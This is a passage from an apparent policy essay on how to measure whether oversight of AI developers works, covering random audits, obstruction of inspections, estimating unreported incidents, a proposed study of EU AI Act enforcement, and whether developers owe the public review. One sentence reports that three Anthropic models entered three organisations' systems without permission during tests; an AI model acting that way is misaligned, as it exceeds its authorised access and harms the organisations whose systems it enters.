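| Developers fear the regulator | Few violations | Developers have usually reported them | Improves |
| The regulator is weak | Many violations | The regulator knows but doesn't act | Hardly changes |
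| The regulator is captured | Many violations | The regulator plays them down | Hardly changes |
| Developers conceal violations | Few in the official files, more on servers and in interviews | Developers have often kept quiet | Improves on paper |
| There is little to find | Few violations | Rare | Was already good |

Random audits are probably the most useful, because neither the developer nor the regulator chooses what the auditors examine. Suppose an audit would find a violation 5% of the time if the rule works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of five clean audits in a row is then 77% if the rule works and 8% if it doesn't, so five clean audits would raise the observer's estimate that the rule works from 47% to about 90%. But the auditors must be good enough to find violations. A compulsory audit is also an intervention itself, so a government that wanted a low count would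 have a reason to cut the audits that could show whether the rule works.

The share of inspections that developers obstruct is a more direct test of a rule against resistance. Obstruction often leaves dated records. In the Temu case, for example, the European Commission's accusation concerns several specific requests for information and documents, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). The share doesn't rise merely because the regulator inspects more often, unlike the number of obstructed inspections. But it falls if inspectors stop asking for anything difficult, so the regulator should also publish the kinds of access it sought.

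Regulators could also publish how long developers take to comply, as long as they include requests that are still open. If a developer answers four requests in 20 days each and has left another unanswered for 200 days, its average for completed requests is 20 days, which doesn't reflect the open request.

Comparing the incidents that outsiders discover with those that developers report can help estimate how many the public doesn't know about. If outsiders discover 10 incidents and developers had already reported 5 of them, developers are probably reporting about half of all incidents. If they reported 20 in total, the true number is around 40. The public knows about 25 of these, the 20 that developers reported and the 5 that only outsiders found, so about 15 remain unknown.

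The method, which ecologists also use to count fish in a lake, assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful for AI. A spectacular break-in will probably be on both lists and a subtle one on neither, so the estimate is likely to be too low. Researchers should leave out incidents that a developer reported only after reading about them in the press.

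### A study of the EU's powers

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect a year before the Commission could penalise anyone for breaking them. This gap offers a rare chance to see whether developers change their conduct when the threat of penalties begins. If they behaved differently in the second year, the threat is a more likely cause than the duties themselves.

Researchers could record each month whether a developer had published the required summary of its training data, how much access it gave outside evaluators and whether it followed their safety recommendations. The Commission asked about the last two in its first requests, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, so it should already have some of this information.

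Researchers could use older models as a comparison group. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Suppose the share of newer models with a published summary rises from 40% to 70% after the powers begin, while the share of older ones rises from 30% to 45%. The increase among older models suggests that 15 points of the newer models' 30-point increase would have happened anyway, and that the threat of intervention accounts for the other 15. To study safety practices, researchers could compare models just above and just below 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which extra safety duties begin.

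This study would have several weaknesses. Developers knew the date in advance, and Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) describes steps that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft were taking around it. If they acted in July because they feared what would begin in August, a simple comparison of the two years would understate the effect. The same company often makes both older and newer models, so it may also apply a new policy for one to the other.

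The summer's incidents would push the estimate the other way. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in happened in mid-July, and that Anthropic revealed late that month that three of its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission during tests. Both companies had good reasons to improve their safeguards even without new EU powers. The AI Office has also launched a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler, so it may receive more reports even if developers behave no worse.

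The timing of a threat can also mislead. On 11 September a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI promised "employee-like access" the next day, but Anthropic's similar offer is at least as likely to have prompted that promise as the Commission's threat.

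The Commission could get better evidence by randomising the order of its next letters. Suppose it chose 30 companies that had not published a training summary, wrote to a random 15 at once and wrote to the rest two months later. If 3 of the 15 waiting companies published in the meantime, at least 10 of the other 15 would have to publish for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The trial could therefore detect only a very large effect, and news of the letters would soon reach the companies still waiting.

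Too few companies develop the most advanced models for a statistical comparison to show convincingly whether intervention works. Suppose there were six such developers and the Commission wrote to three of them. The strongest evidence that the letters worked would be if those three complied and the other three didn't. But even if the letters made no difference, a split that clean, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. Researchers would learn more about these companies from internal records showing who changed a launch plan, when and why.

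### Is review owed to the public anyway?

All these measures treat review as valuable because of its effect on developers. On another view, developers owe the public review whatever its effect. The philosopher Rainer Forst argues that people have a basic right to a justification for the rules and institutions that govern them. One could extend this right to cover companies that impose serious risks on people without their consent. Developers would then owe those people review, because they can't judge a developer's justification if nobody independent may check it.

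The Medicare breach shows the appeal of this view. The harm was minor, but OpenAI got to decide whether Australia heard about it. That would have been objectionable even if OpenAI had sent its email the same morning. An audit that finds nothing and changes nothing can still give people something they were due, much as a court should hear a defendant even when the verdict seems obvious. The number of interventions would then be irrelevant, and it would matter more whether reviewers got access and whether the public could read their findings.

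But a duty to be open doesn't settle how open a developer must be. Review costs money, delays useful products and can expose model weights that the public wants kept safe. Letting reviewers test the model in a secured room, for instance, might be open enough.

Oversight can also be too strict. In Bova and colleagues' model, a government regulator that always investigates thoroughly stops all the unsafe behaviour that society wants stopped. But it also punishes companies when the danger is small and skipping precautions would bring a valuable product much sooner. This drawback matters much less if the companies' products could greatly harm outsiders, as frontier models might.

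The argument based on what developers owe the public seems strongest for requirements that cost little, such as telling a government that a model has broken into its systems. Permanent access to a company's training runs could cost millions a year and put valuable secrets at risk, so supporters of that access should also have to show that it makes people safer.
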